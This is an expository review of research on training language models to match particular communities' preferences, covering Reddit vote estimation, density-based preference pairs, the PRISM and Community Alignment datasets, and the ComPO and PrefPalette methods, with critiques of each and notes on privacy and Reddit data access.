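A net score doesn't show how divided the voters were. A comment with a net score of +10 may have 15 upvotes and 5 downvotes, which is 75% approval, or 110 upvotes and 100 downvotes, which is 52%. Reddit's API gives only the net score for comments, so any dataset built from these scores treats the two cases as equal.

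Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tried to recover the missing information for a benchmark of how well models predict communities' preferences. For posts, unlike comments, Reddit also publishes the percentage of votes that are upvotes. Lin and Wei used this percentage, $r$, together with the comment's net score to infer its upvotes $U$ and downvotes $D$. They then estimated the comment's share of upvotes as

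$$\hat r=\frac{\alpha_0+U}{\alpha_0+\beta_0+U+D},\qquad \alpha_0=r\,k_0,\quad \beta_0=(1-r)\,k_0.$$

This Bayesian estimate amounts to adding $k_0$ imaginary votes to the comment, split in the same proportion as the post's votes. The estimate stays close to the post's percentage when the comment has few votes of its own, and depends mostly on the comment's $U$ and $D$ when it has many.

The weakness is that $r$ describes the question and not the answer. Readers may all welcome a question about the New Deal and still disagree about a particular reply. The simplest way to infer $U$ and $D$ is to assume that the comment has the same percentage of upvotes as the post. A net score $s$ then implies

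$$U+D=\frac{s}{2r-1}.$$

If 75% of the votes on a post are upvotes, the equation gives a comment with a score of +10 15 upvotes and 5 downvotes. If the post's figure is 52.4%, the equation gives the same comment 110 upvotes and 100 downvotes. The apparent disagreement about the comment therefore comes entirely from votes on the post. The equation also fails when a comment has a negative score but its post has mostly upvotes, so these cases need a different assumption.

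If Lin and Wei inferred the votes this way, the Bayesian step cannot correct the problem. The real and imaginary votes both have the proportion $r$, so $\hat r$ equals $r$ for every comment in the thread.

Finally, Lin and Wei turn these estimates into a distribution over the available answers by dividing each answer's expected upvotes, $\alpha_0+U$, by the total for all the answers. Suppose the post has 75% upvotes, $k_0$ is 20, and two answers have net scores of +10 and +40. The inferred upvotes are 15 and 60, and adding the 15 imaginary upvotes to each gives 30 and 75. The first answer therefore gets 29% of the distribution and the second gets 71%, although the estimated approval is 75% for both.

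These answers differ in their number of votes. The difference could arise because four times as many people saw one of them, even if readers liked both equally. It could also arise because the more popular answer was better, but the formula includes neither the time of posting nor the number of views, so it cannot separate approval from exposure. The 71% also does not mean that 71% of members would choose that answer, because one person can upvote both.

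View counts would help by letting a developer calculate upvotes per reader. Showing comments in random order would help more. Glenski and Weninger describe an earlier experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order gave the least biased ratings. It also showed readers more posts that did not interest them, so a commercial forum has little reason to use it.

### Preferences inferred from accepted replies

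Some communities have few usable votes, and asking members of a sensitive community to compare answers can be intrusive. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (DGRO; Gerard and Volkova, 2026) needs neither votes nor annotators. It assumes that members probably prefer the kinds of reply their community repeatedly accepts.

The method starts with a collection of replies that the community has accepted, along with the posts they answered. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For a new post $h$, the method finds the most similar earlier posts, 150 of them in the main experiments, and looks at the replies they received. It then gives a candidate answer with embedding $x$ the density

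$$p(x\mid h)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal B(h)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal B(h)}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\mathcal B(h)$ is the set of similar posts, $x_j$ is the embedding of the accepted reply to post $j$, and $\sigma$ sets how close two replies must be to count as similar. The density is high if many accepted replies lie near the candidate. Given two candidates, DGRO treats the denser one as preferred. The resulting preference pairs then train a model with ordinary DPO.

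Gerard and Volkova first tested the density on seven subreddits from SHP, where votes provide a label to check against. The pool of reference replies included both preferred and non-preferred comments, without labels. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each method picked the comment that the votes favoured:

| Subreddit | Density near similar posts | Density among 1,000 random replies | Supervised reward model |
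|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 72 | 60 | 74 |
| r/askhr | 71 | 68 | 75 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 65 | 49 | 72 |
| r/asksocialscience | 64 | 59 | 80 |
| r/changemyview | 61 | 57 | 68 |
| r/askbaking | 60 | 53 | 65 |
| r/askculinary | 57 | 51 | 72 |

The density method scored 57% to 72%, against 65% to 80% for a reward model trained on labelled preferences. The reward model was ahead by about 15 points in r/askculinary and r/asksocialscience. The two methods were only two points apart in r/AskHistorians, but that subreddit had just 164 test pairs, so the difference is about three pairs. In every subreddit, comparing a reply with replies to similar posts worked better than comparing it with random replies.

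Density predicted votes more accurately when one comment had a much higher score than the other. Gerard and Volkova argue that a fixed bias in the method would not produce this pattern, but it could. If longer replies happened to have higher density, and readers also tended to prefer them, accuracy would probably be highest where the scores differed most. The result therefore doesn't show why density predicts votes.

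Density also measures how typical an answer is, not how good it is. If most replies in r/AskHistorians repeat a standard account of the New Deal, an excellent answer that challenges it could receive a low density, though it could still get the most votes.

Gerard and Volkova then trained models for eating disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and for Russian-language communities that discuss conflict on the social network VK. They compared DGRO with supervised fine-tuning on the same communities' text. Three language models judged the results, using real replies from the community as a reference. DGRO's win rate was 53.8% on Reddit, 55.3% on VK, 56.9% on Twitter and 57.6% on the forums. (The paper's text gives 58.8% for Reddit, but its table has 53.8%, with a margin of 3.1 points.) These gains are modest, and the Reddit result is barely distinguishable from an even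 split.

The language model judges rated answers for relevance and for authenticity, meaning how well an answer matched the community's usual tone and way of interacting. Human experts checked 200 examples using the same criteria, and the judges agreed with the experts' majority verdict 78% of the time. Neither criterion measures whether an answer is good for the person who receives it, so a reply that encourages someone in an eating disorder forum to eat less could still be rated as authentic.

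One of Gerard and Volkova's examples shows how the training pairs can go wrong. Someone in an eating disorder community had defended pharmacies that make their own versions of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. A real reply warned that nobody could guarantee these versions were safe. Neither generated candidate addressed the point, and DGRO ranked the one that explained how a ketogenic diet works higher. Both candidates lay far from any accepted reply, where the density estimate is mostly noise, but the method still had to rank them. Training on that pair would reward an irrelevant explanation of a diet in a forum for people with eating disorders.

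Gerard and Volkova argue that accepted replies show how a community behaves in practice, but not that the behaviour is right or that members consent to a model imitating it. Which replies remain visible depends on moderators, the platform and whoever is most active, while people who only read or who have left contribute nothing. They therefore recommend treating DGRO as a tool for analysis unless a community has agreed to its use and can oversee it.

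The distinction is clear when a researcher only measures density, but it is harder to maintain during training, because DPO makes the model produce more high-density responses. A developer who deploys that model acts on the norm, whether or not they endorse it. Gerard and Volkova accept that any correction must come from outside the method, for example from filtering the data or adding safety rules afterwards.

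### Privacy and access to Reddit data

Kumar and colleagues are partly right that group data avoid privacy concerns, since ComPRed contains no usernames and no record of how any one person voted. But they also warn that a model that learns what each subreddit prefers could help someone infer its members' beliefs, interests or behaviour. This matters particularly for the subreddits about gender and sexuality, where membership alone may be sensitive. They add that people often delete old comments, and that there may be no way to make a trained model forget them.

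Leaving out usernames does not make comments anonymous. dipikakhullar replaced usernames with codes but warns that anyone can still identify a writer by searching for a quoted passage. The same risk applies to any dataset that reproduces public comments word for word. Group data therefore protect voters' privacy much better than commenters'.

Collecting new data of this kind is becoming much harder. Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* that Reddit is closing public access to its API. Reddit stopped accepting new requests on 31 October 2026, will start cutting off unregistered users on 12 January 2027, and plans to end the remaining public access in March. Only partners with written agreements are exempt, so academic researchers will need an agreement or a project that can run on Reddit's own developer platform. Lin and Wei used the official API to collect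 comments up to September 2025, but a researcher without an agreement could not start a similar project now.

Reddit is restricting other ways of collecting its data too. It set 13 November 2026 as the end date for its RSS feeds, which let software follow new posts without logging in. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most users will get no replacement. Reddit is also moving towards requiring people to log in before they can read, according to *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (Marketplace, 2026). In an interview quoted in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026), its chief executive said the reasons included preventing scraping, improving the user experience and strengthening the advertising business.

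Older collections are still available. Ai2's *compred* page offers ComPRed for download under a licence that permits reuse with attribution. But ComPRed's comments date from April 2023 or earlier, so a model trained on them learns what each subreddit's voters liked then. Researchers without an agreement will find it hard to check whether those preferences have changed.

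## Asking identified people for their preferences

A developer can recruit people, ask them about themselves, and store an identifier with every judgement they make. This costs more than copying votes from Reddit, but it lets the developer see disagreement within a group. If 60% of a group prefer a long answer about the New Deal, identified data show who the other 40% are and whether they also want short answers to other questions.

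The developer can also form groups after collecting the data, without questioning anyone again. Ruth's judgements can help train a model for Americans, for people over 55, for college graduates, or for a cluster of people who make similar choices to hers.

Many developers discard this information. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples. Error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Yet the major public datasets either have one annotator per example or merge several people's labels into one. HelpSteer2's creators at first published only the average of five people's scores and released the individual scores later.

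### PRISM

The best-known early dataset of this kind is PRISM, the predecessor of PRISM-X. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They also described their values in a short text and wrote instructions that an AI model should always follow.

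Kirk and colleagues then asked each participant to have six conversations with models: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial in the participant's community or country. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the highest-rated model. This produced 68,371 ratings, each with a participant's identifier. A developer can turn them into preference pairs by treating the higher-rated answer as preferred.

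People's preferences differed even within sets of near-identical prompts. In one such set, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Some of the difference may come from the models, because participants did not all see the same answers. When US participants chose among four models, no model was their favourite more than 45% of the time.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) groups PRISM's participants by country after their preferences were collected, and trains a reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. It tests each model on people whose ratings were kept out of training, so the results measure how well some participants' preferences predict those of others from the same country.

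A general reward model picked the preferred answer 58.6% of the time on average. Further training on each country's pairs raised this to 62.1%, although accuracy fell in South Africa. Some of the gain may come from adapting to PRISM's short answers and controversial topics rather than to national preferences. The main comparison can't rule this out because it has no model trained on all seven countries together.

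Oh and colleagues also tried training only on pairs where a country's participants disagreed with the general model. Accuracy dropped to 46.9%, worse than guessing. Presumably the models learned to reverse preferences that the country shares with everyone else, much as DPO exaggerated the differences between clusters in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment.

PRISM's participants all spoke English, and its figure of "75 countries" overstates its geographic coverage because it refers to where they were born. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that they came from only one African country and two South American ones, presumably based on where they lived.

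### Answers that nobody offers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that identifying the annotators does not help if the answers they choose between are too alike. Researchers at Meta led the study, which first appeared in 2025.

Their example is a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. If the model writes only secular replies, religious annotators can still choose the warmest or the shortest, but they can't express a preference for a religious one. Both the preferred and the rejected answer in the DPO loss are then secular, so training makes one secular reply more likely than another.

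To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They used two dimensions of values that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values emphasise religion, family and authority, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and openness to social change.
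- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasise autonomy and diversity.

Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, such as a request for a wedding toast. Every prompt came with four answers. For most prompts, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of one of these dimensions, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. A participant's position on each dimension was their average score.

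Then 21 models answered the same prompts in English, and GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned. Almost all the models scored towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the two dimensions. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of human scores were at least that high on both. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

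The main analysis leaves out every choice of Llama's default answer, so the 41% does not mean that people disliked the models' answers 59% of the time. The default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, so including it would have given one end of the scale two of the four options. People chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random. Many people therefore lean towards values that models rarely express, but in three of the five countries people still chose a typical model answer more than half the time.

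### Writing different answers on purpose

Developers usually generate candidate answers by independent sampling, running the same model several times with some randomness. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness, did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

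If each answer has the same chance $p$ of being traditional, then

$$P(\text{at least one of four is traditional})=1-(1-p)^4.$$

Setting this to 15% gives a $p$ of about 4%. Two independent answers then differ on this dimension with probability $2p(1-p)$, or about 8%. A model could learn whether someone prefers traditional answers only from the pairs that differ.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They instruct one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", and it writes all four together, so it can take the earlier answers into account when it writes the later ones. Of the resulting sets, 60% contained a traditional answer and 53% a survival answer, though the instruction mentioned neither.

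Negative correlation alone cannot explain this increase. If the models wrote traditional answers no more often than before but never put two in the same set, a set would contain one with probability at most $4p$, which is never more than 1.46 times the probability under independent sampling. That would raise 15% to at most 22%, so the instruction must also have made the models write traditional answers more often.

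The study then tested whether more varied candidates help a model learn. The prompts came from PRISM, with three different sources of answers: independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama-3.3-70B. An AI judge, GPT-4o, supplied the labels by choosing whichever answer best fitted a given value. The same judge then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. These are the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

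| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Using 21 models helped little because they all leaned the same way. Zhang and colleagues report that, across the three fine-tuning methods and two model sizes, win rates rose from near chance to around 70–90%, except for secular-rational values, where they reached only 55–70%. Giving the model ten examples in its prompt, with no training, worked less reliably. For survival values, the smaller model's win rate was 43% with negatively correlated examples, lower than the 49% with PRISM's original answers.

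No human chose the answers, so the experiment gives stronger evidence for the problem than for the solution. If a model cannot learn the preferences of a judge that labels every pair by a single value, it is unlikely to learn the same preferences from people, who also care about tone and length. The high win rates show that a model can learn what GPT-4o considers traditional, but a religious person might still find the resulting answers insincere. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only these two dimensions, so negatively correlated sampling may work less well for other differences.

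### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect preferences from people. Their dataset, Community Alignment, covers the same five countries as the survey but has different participants, whom a data-labelling company recruited in two waves during 2025. It is much larger than PRISM:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
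| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Here a comparison means one person's judgement of one set of answers. In Community Alignment, the annotator picks the best of four answers, so each comparison can yield three preference pairs. The first set in a conversation contains one default answer and three negatively correlated ones, and later sets contain four negatively correlated answers. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. They were instructed to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might want.

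The 2,582 shared prompts are the most useful part for studying groups, because at least ten people judged the same answers to each. Disagreements between them therefore cannot come from seeing different answers, as they could in PRISM. But the researchers kept politics, health, human rights and emotional problems out of the prompts they prepared, which probably excluded messages about grief. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but only one person judged the answers to each of those.

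The number of judgements per person also makes it possible to study individuals. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for finding features of answers, such as informality, that explain people's choices. The paper reports that learning how much weight each Community Alignment annotator gives to subjective features improved predictions of their preferences.

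### Disagreement within and between countries

These annotators are easy to group by country, but the survey of 15,000 people suggests that doing so might not help much. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within each country on both dimensions of values, and very similar distributions across the five countries. They suspect the similarity arose because their prompts were everyday ones, whereas Inglehart and Welzel found national differences by asking about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. If a user asks for a wedding toast, knowing that they are Brazilian rather than French would reveal little about the values they want in the answer.

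Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, report what looks like the opposite. They took 500 people's answers to an international survey of values. The people were from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and a simple classifier identified a person's country from their answers 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Both findings can be true, as an example with two countries and 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions shows. In one country 60% of people say yes to each question, and in the other 40% do. Two people from the same country disagree on a given question 48% of the time, compared with 52% for two people from different countries, so sharing a nationality barely affects whether they agree. Yet anyone who counts a person's yes answers can identify the country about 98% of the time, because 100 small differences add up. A user who asks an assistant one question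 is affected only by the small difference on that question, so a classifier's success is weak evidence that country-specific models would serve individuals better.

Researchers have used Community Alignment to train models for individual countries. Agarwal and colleagues did so with DPO, as a comparison for their own dataset, which AI models generated from survey responses. They measured how closely each model's answers matched its country's average scores in a separate survey of managers. Training on Community Alignment brought the model moderately closer for India but not for Brazil, although Brazil had more training data. *PALMs* (2026) also trains one model per country on Community Alignment, but it attaches a description of a person to each preference pair, which gives the model some information about differences within the country.

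Matching a country's average values is a different goal from satisfying its people. Agarwal and colleagues asked evaluators which answer was more typical of their country's values, and explicitly avoided asking which one they agreed with. Someone can recognise an answer as typically Indian and still not want it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a model risks stereotyping users if it assumes they all hold their country's typical values.

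*Whose Norms?* (2026) found in its human study that participants from the same country agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. One explanation it offers is that people notice more variety among their compatriots and rely on simpler ideas about foreigners. A country label might therefore be least informative for questions about the user's own country.

Community Alignment's shared prompts allow a more direct test. A researcher can compare how often two people from the same country choose different answers with how often two people from different countries do. The comparison is fair only if people in both countries judged translations of the same answers.

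### Paid annotators and community voters

Paying people for preferences is expensive. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay totalled about £16,000, or 23 pence per rating. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. ComPRed did not have to pay voters for its training pairs.

Votes also cover answers that a model would rarely write. A religious subreddit contains religious replies to posts about grief because its members wrote them, so nobody needs to instruct a model to produce varied answers. Paid annotation covers languages and prompts better. ComPRed contains only English text and only questions that people happened to post, whereas Zhang and colleagues could choose their languages and ask many people about the same prompt.

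Neither method reaches a representative group of people. Voters are a small, self-selected share of a community's readers, while paid annotators tend to be well educated. In Community Alignment's American sample, 77% had a degree and only 8% had no education beyond secondary school. The Indian sample was 69% male. All annotators needed some English because the instructions were in English, and those over 55 often needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues offer a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

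The two sources can also show opposite preferences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* found that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while PRISM's annotators disfavour them. These are different people in different situations. Reddit users are often looking for entertainment, while paid annotators are assessing a machine.

Paid annotators also usually have to answer, whereas a Reddit user with no opinion can scroll past. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often express no real preference. It suggests checking whether each person answers consistently. Like Saravanan and colleagues' repeated questions, this requires data that links each answer to the person who gave it.

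Paid annotation has a clear advantage for learning about individuals, though it poses some risk to their privacy. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes but warn that risks remain, because participants discussed sensitive subjects and described themselves in detail.

Even a detailed profile can omit the setting of a request. A labelling platform would show Ruth answers about the New Deal without a subreddit, so her choices could not reveal that she wants different answers in different forums.

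## Telling the model which community it serves

A developer who knows which subreddit each preference pair came from can put that subreddit's name in the model's input. Kumar and colleagues published this method in 2025 and call it community preference optimisation, or ComPO. It needs no new kind of model or extra training stage, and one model can serve every community named in its training data.

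### How ComPO uses the name

The idea comes from recommender systems, which learn about each user as well as each product. An ordinary language model gives the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. ComPO trains a model of $\pi(y\mid x,r)$, where $r$ is the subreddit. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Put the subreddit's name, as ordinary text, in front of every question.
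2. Fine-tune the model to reproduce the preferred answer in each pair, given the name and the question.
3. Keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference model.
4. Train with DPO on the preference pairs, again with the name in front of each question.

To get an answer for a community, the developer puts that community's name before the new question. Kumar and colleagues considered inventing a special symbol for each subreddit, but earlier research had found that ordinary words work just as well, and using ordinary words avoids enlarging the model's vocabulary with every new community.

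The loss is the DPO loss with $r$ added to every probability:

$$s_\theta(y\mid x,r)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,r)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,r)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ComPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w\mid x,r)-s_\theta(y_l\mid x,r)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose someone asks the same question about immigration in r/AskALiberal and in r/Conservative, and the two communities prefer opposite answers, A and B. Let $d$ be A's score minus B's. Without the names, one preference pair from each subreddit contributes

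$$-\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest when $d=0$. The two pairs push equally hard in opposite directions, so the model ends up with the same odds between A and B as the reference model. With the names, each community has its own difference, and the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(d_{\text{liberal}})-\log\sigma(-d_{\text{conservative}}).$$

Training can now raise $d_{\text{liberal}}$ and lower $d_{\text{conservative}}$ at the same time, and both changes reduce the loss.

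Communities rarely contribute equal amounts of data, so a model trained on two opposed communities is more likely to learn the larger one's preference than to learn no preference. Kumar and colleagues' dataset, ComPRed, has 8,875 training pairs from r/AskALiberal and 2,937 from r/Conservative. If every liberal pair favoured A and every conservative pair favoured B, 75% of the pairs would favour A. The best unconditioned model would then give A to conservatives practically every time, assuming that the reference model gives A and B equal probability and that $\beta$ is 0.1, the value used for ComPO.

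In practice, the two communities hardly ever vote on the same pair of comments, so the model has to learn each community's general tendencies from different questions and apply them to a new one. It also has to be trained on both communities. In ComPRed, Ruth's two subreddits belong to different themes, history and politics, so the published experiment would have needed two models to answer her.

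### What the name adds

Kumar and colleagues tested the value of the name in two ways, both using Llama 2 7B, which dates from 2023. First they trained reward models with and without the name and measured how often each gave the higher score to the comment that voters preferred. Then they trained ComPO and compared its answers with those of a DPO model that never saw the name. GPT-4 acted as judge. It received the subreddit's name, the question and two answers in random order, and had to pick the answer that would get more upvotes there. All the figures are percentages:

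| Theme | Reward model accuracy without name | Reward model accuracy with name | ComPO's win rate against DPO | Win rate of a random name against the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 46.1 |

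Adding the community's name raised reward model accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. In the history theme, the gain of 1.1 points is about eight of the 714 test pairs. Generated answers improved more, with ComPO beating DPO in every theme.

The last column comes from giving ComPO the name of a random subreddit from the same theme. These answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with the answers it gave under the correct name. The model therefore uses the name, and a wrong name makes its answers worse, especially in politics.

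Adding the community's name to supervised fine-tuning helped much less. The model trained with the name won about 50% of comparisons against the model trained without it in finance, science and politics, 52% in gender and sexuality, and 55% in history. Kumar and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning alone does not personalise the model. This is nearly right, but the gain in history is probably too large to be chance.

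DPO may make the community's name affect ComPO's answers by exaggerating what distinguishes each community, as it did with Mohammadi and colleagues' clusters of annotators. The answers for r/Conservative might then sound more conservative than members' real comments. Kumar and colleagues did not compare these answers with real comments, so their results can't confirm this.

In politics, DPO without the community's name beat the plain fine-tuned model in 58.2% of comparisons, and ComPO beat the same model in 59.9%. If each model had a single level of quality on the Bradley–Terry scale, ComPO should have beaten DPO in about 52% of comparisons, but it won 59.7%. The same thing happened in the other themes. Perhaps GPT-4 mostly picks the clearer or more fluent answer when two answers differ in general quality, and considers the community only when they are about equally good.

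A subreddit's name should also help less if the question already reveals which subreddit it came from. To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subreddit from the question alone. It identified r/genealogy almost perfectly but did poorly on r/Conservative. ComPO won more often when the classifier was less confident, but the relationship was weak, though statistically significant. By their estimate, if ComPO has a 56% chance of winning when the classifier gives the true subreddit a probability of 99%, it has about a 59% chance when that probability is 1%. Questions that reveal their subreddit therefore explain little of why ComPO does not win more often.

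### Judges who guessed what members would like

Kumar and colleagues also wanted human judges, ideally members of the communities, but could not recruit enough members. Instead they looked for Reddit users who resembled them, such as women for r/AskWomen and conservatives for r/Conservative. Of these annotators, 58% used the relevant subreddit at least occasionally and 13% used it daily. The others spent a few minutes browsing it first.

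Three annotators judged each of 239 questions from eight subreddits. Across the 717 judgements, they chose ComPO's answer 46.5% of the time and DPO's 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The margin of error on this 9.4-point lead is about nine points, because annotators often agreed on the same question and their judgements are therefore not independent. The lead was largest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, though from only 29 questions. Results were mixed in the history subreddits, where the improvement had been largest in GPT-4's evaluation.

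Some of ComPO's lead over DPO may come from giving fewer broken answers rather than from the community information. At least one annotator marked the answer as gibberish or repetitive in 18.8% of cases for DPO and 14.2% for ComPO.

Agreement between annotators was modest, with a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When more than three people had judged a batch, Kumar and colleagues kept the three who agreed most, so agreement among everyone they recruited was probably lower.

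The instructions told annotators to predict the community's taste and ignore their own. If they found that difficult, they were told to imagine the most typical member and choose for that person. They were also told to treat factual errors as minor. The experiment therefore measures what outsiders and occasional users think a typical member would upvote, not which answer a member such as Ruth would find more useful.

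GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority 69.8% of the time, but both were guessing, so their agreement doesn't show that either was right. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) asked a later model, GPT-4o, which of two real comments had received more votes. The model was right 57.9% of the time on average across 45 subreddits, and 66.8% in r/AskHistorians.

A judge that is right 58% of the time and makes random mistakes would give even a perfect model a win rate of 58%. ComPO's win rate in politics was 60%. So GPT-4 either judged these answers better than GPT-4o judged real comments, or made mistakes that favoured ComPO. Stereotypes could cause such mistakes. If GPT-4 predicts that r/Conservative will upvote anything that sounds conservative, it will reward a model that has learned to sound conservative, whether or not members would.

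Two other studies confirm that general-purpose models are poor at predicting votes. Lin and Wei gave 17 models a profile of a community and roughly four possible answers to a question. The models picked the community's preferred answer 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and did worse for smaller communities. They did better when given raw conversations from the community instead of a summary.

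*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could separate highly upvoted comments from ordinary ones in 15 subreddits. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random highly upvoted comment above a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o reached 0.62 at best, while a much smaller model fine-tuned on votes reached 0.71. With simple prompts, the general-purpose models rejected over 80% of the comments that communities had valued, often because the comments were short or rude, or relied on an inside joke.

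Goyal and colleagues also found that adding the subreddit's name and description raised scores by 0.01 to 0.03. For the fine-tuned models, adding the comment being answered raised scores by a further 0.05, so the community label was less informative than the conversation itself. All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict votes better.

Kumar and colleagues did not compare ComPO with a strong assistant that has the subreddit's name in its prompt. They briefly tried adding the name to the prompts of their other models, which had not been trained with it, and found no improvement and some garbled text. A more capable model might handle the instruction well, so the experiment can't show that a developer needs to train on community votes.

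### PrefPalette: what each community rewards

A developer cannot see what the model has learned about a community from its name in the prompt. PrefPalette is meant to make this visible by predicting votes from 19 attributes of a comment. Nine concern style and manner, including formality, verbosity, humour, sarcasm and empathy. The other ten are basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, security, achievement and hedonism.

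To measure each attribute, Li and colleagues first had a large model, Llama 3 405B, rewrite comments at five levels of that attribute while keeping the meaning and everything else as constant as possible. For instance, the versions of a comment about a medical symptom ranged from a scornful complaint to an outpouring of gratitude. They then trained a small model for each attribute to give a higher score to the version with more of it, using the same loss as an ordinary reward model.

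To predict votes, PrefPalette combines these small models with another model that reads the post and the comment:

$$h=h_{\text{text}}+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{19}\alpha_i\,h_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{19}\alpha_i=1.$$

Here $h_{\text{text}}$ is the list of numbers that represents the post and comment, $h_i$ is the list from the model for attribute $i$, and $\gamma$ sets how much the attributes count overall. The weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the text, so humour can count heavily in one discussion and hardly at all in another. A final layer turns $h$ into a score. Training drops the attribute part more and more often, so that the main model learns to score comments without the 19 small attribute models.

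Li and colleagues summarise the result as a 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o. This is a relative figure: accuracy rose from 57.9% to 84.9%, or 27 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from training on votes, which GPT-4o had not done for this task:

| Method | Accuracy across 45 subreddits | Accuracy on later comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.9% | – |
| Reward model trained on votes | 80.9% | 56.2% |
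| The same with information about time (ValueScope) | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% |

Without any attributes, PrefPalette scored 83.7%, so the attributes added 1.2 points on average. They added about four points in r/humor and one in r/Conservative. Information about time added 2.8 points, more than all 19 attributes together. Early comments collect more votes, so these models may partly be predicting exposure. Li and colleagues describe choosing pairs by vote totals and do not mention SHP's rule about posting times, so the accuracies aren't comparable with those of the ComPO reward models.

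PrefPalette, trained on data from 2022, lost over 15 points on comments from January 2023. Either communities' tastes change quickly or the models rely on passing topics. In both cases, a developer would have to keep collecting votes, which Reddit is making difficult.

Averaged over a subreddit's comments, the attribute weights were highest for verbosity and stimulation in r/AskHistorians, and for sarcasm and directness in r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories of following bad orders to the letter. The high weight on verbosity fits Ruth's wish for long answers in r/AskHistorians. But a weight measures only how strongly the model uses an attribute, so readers may dislike an attribute with a high weight.

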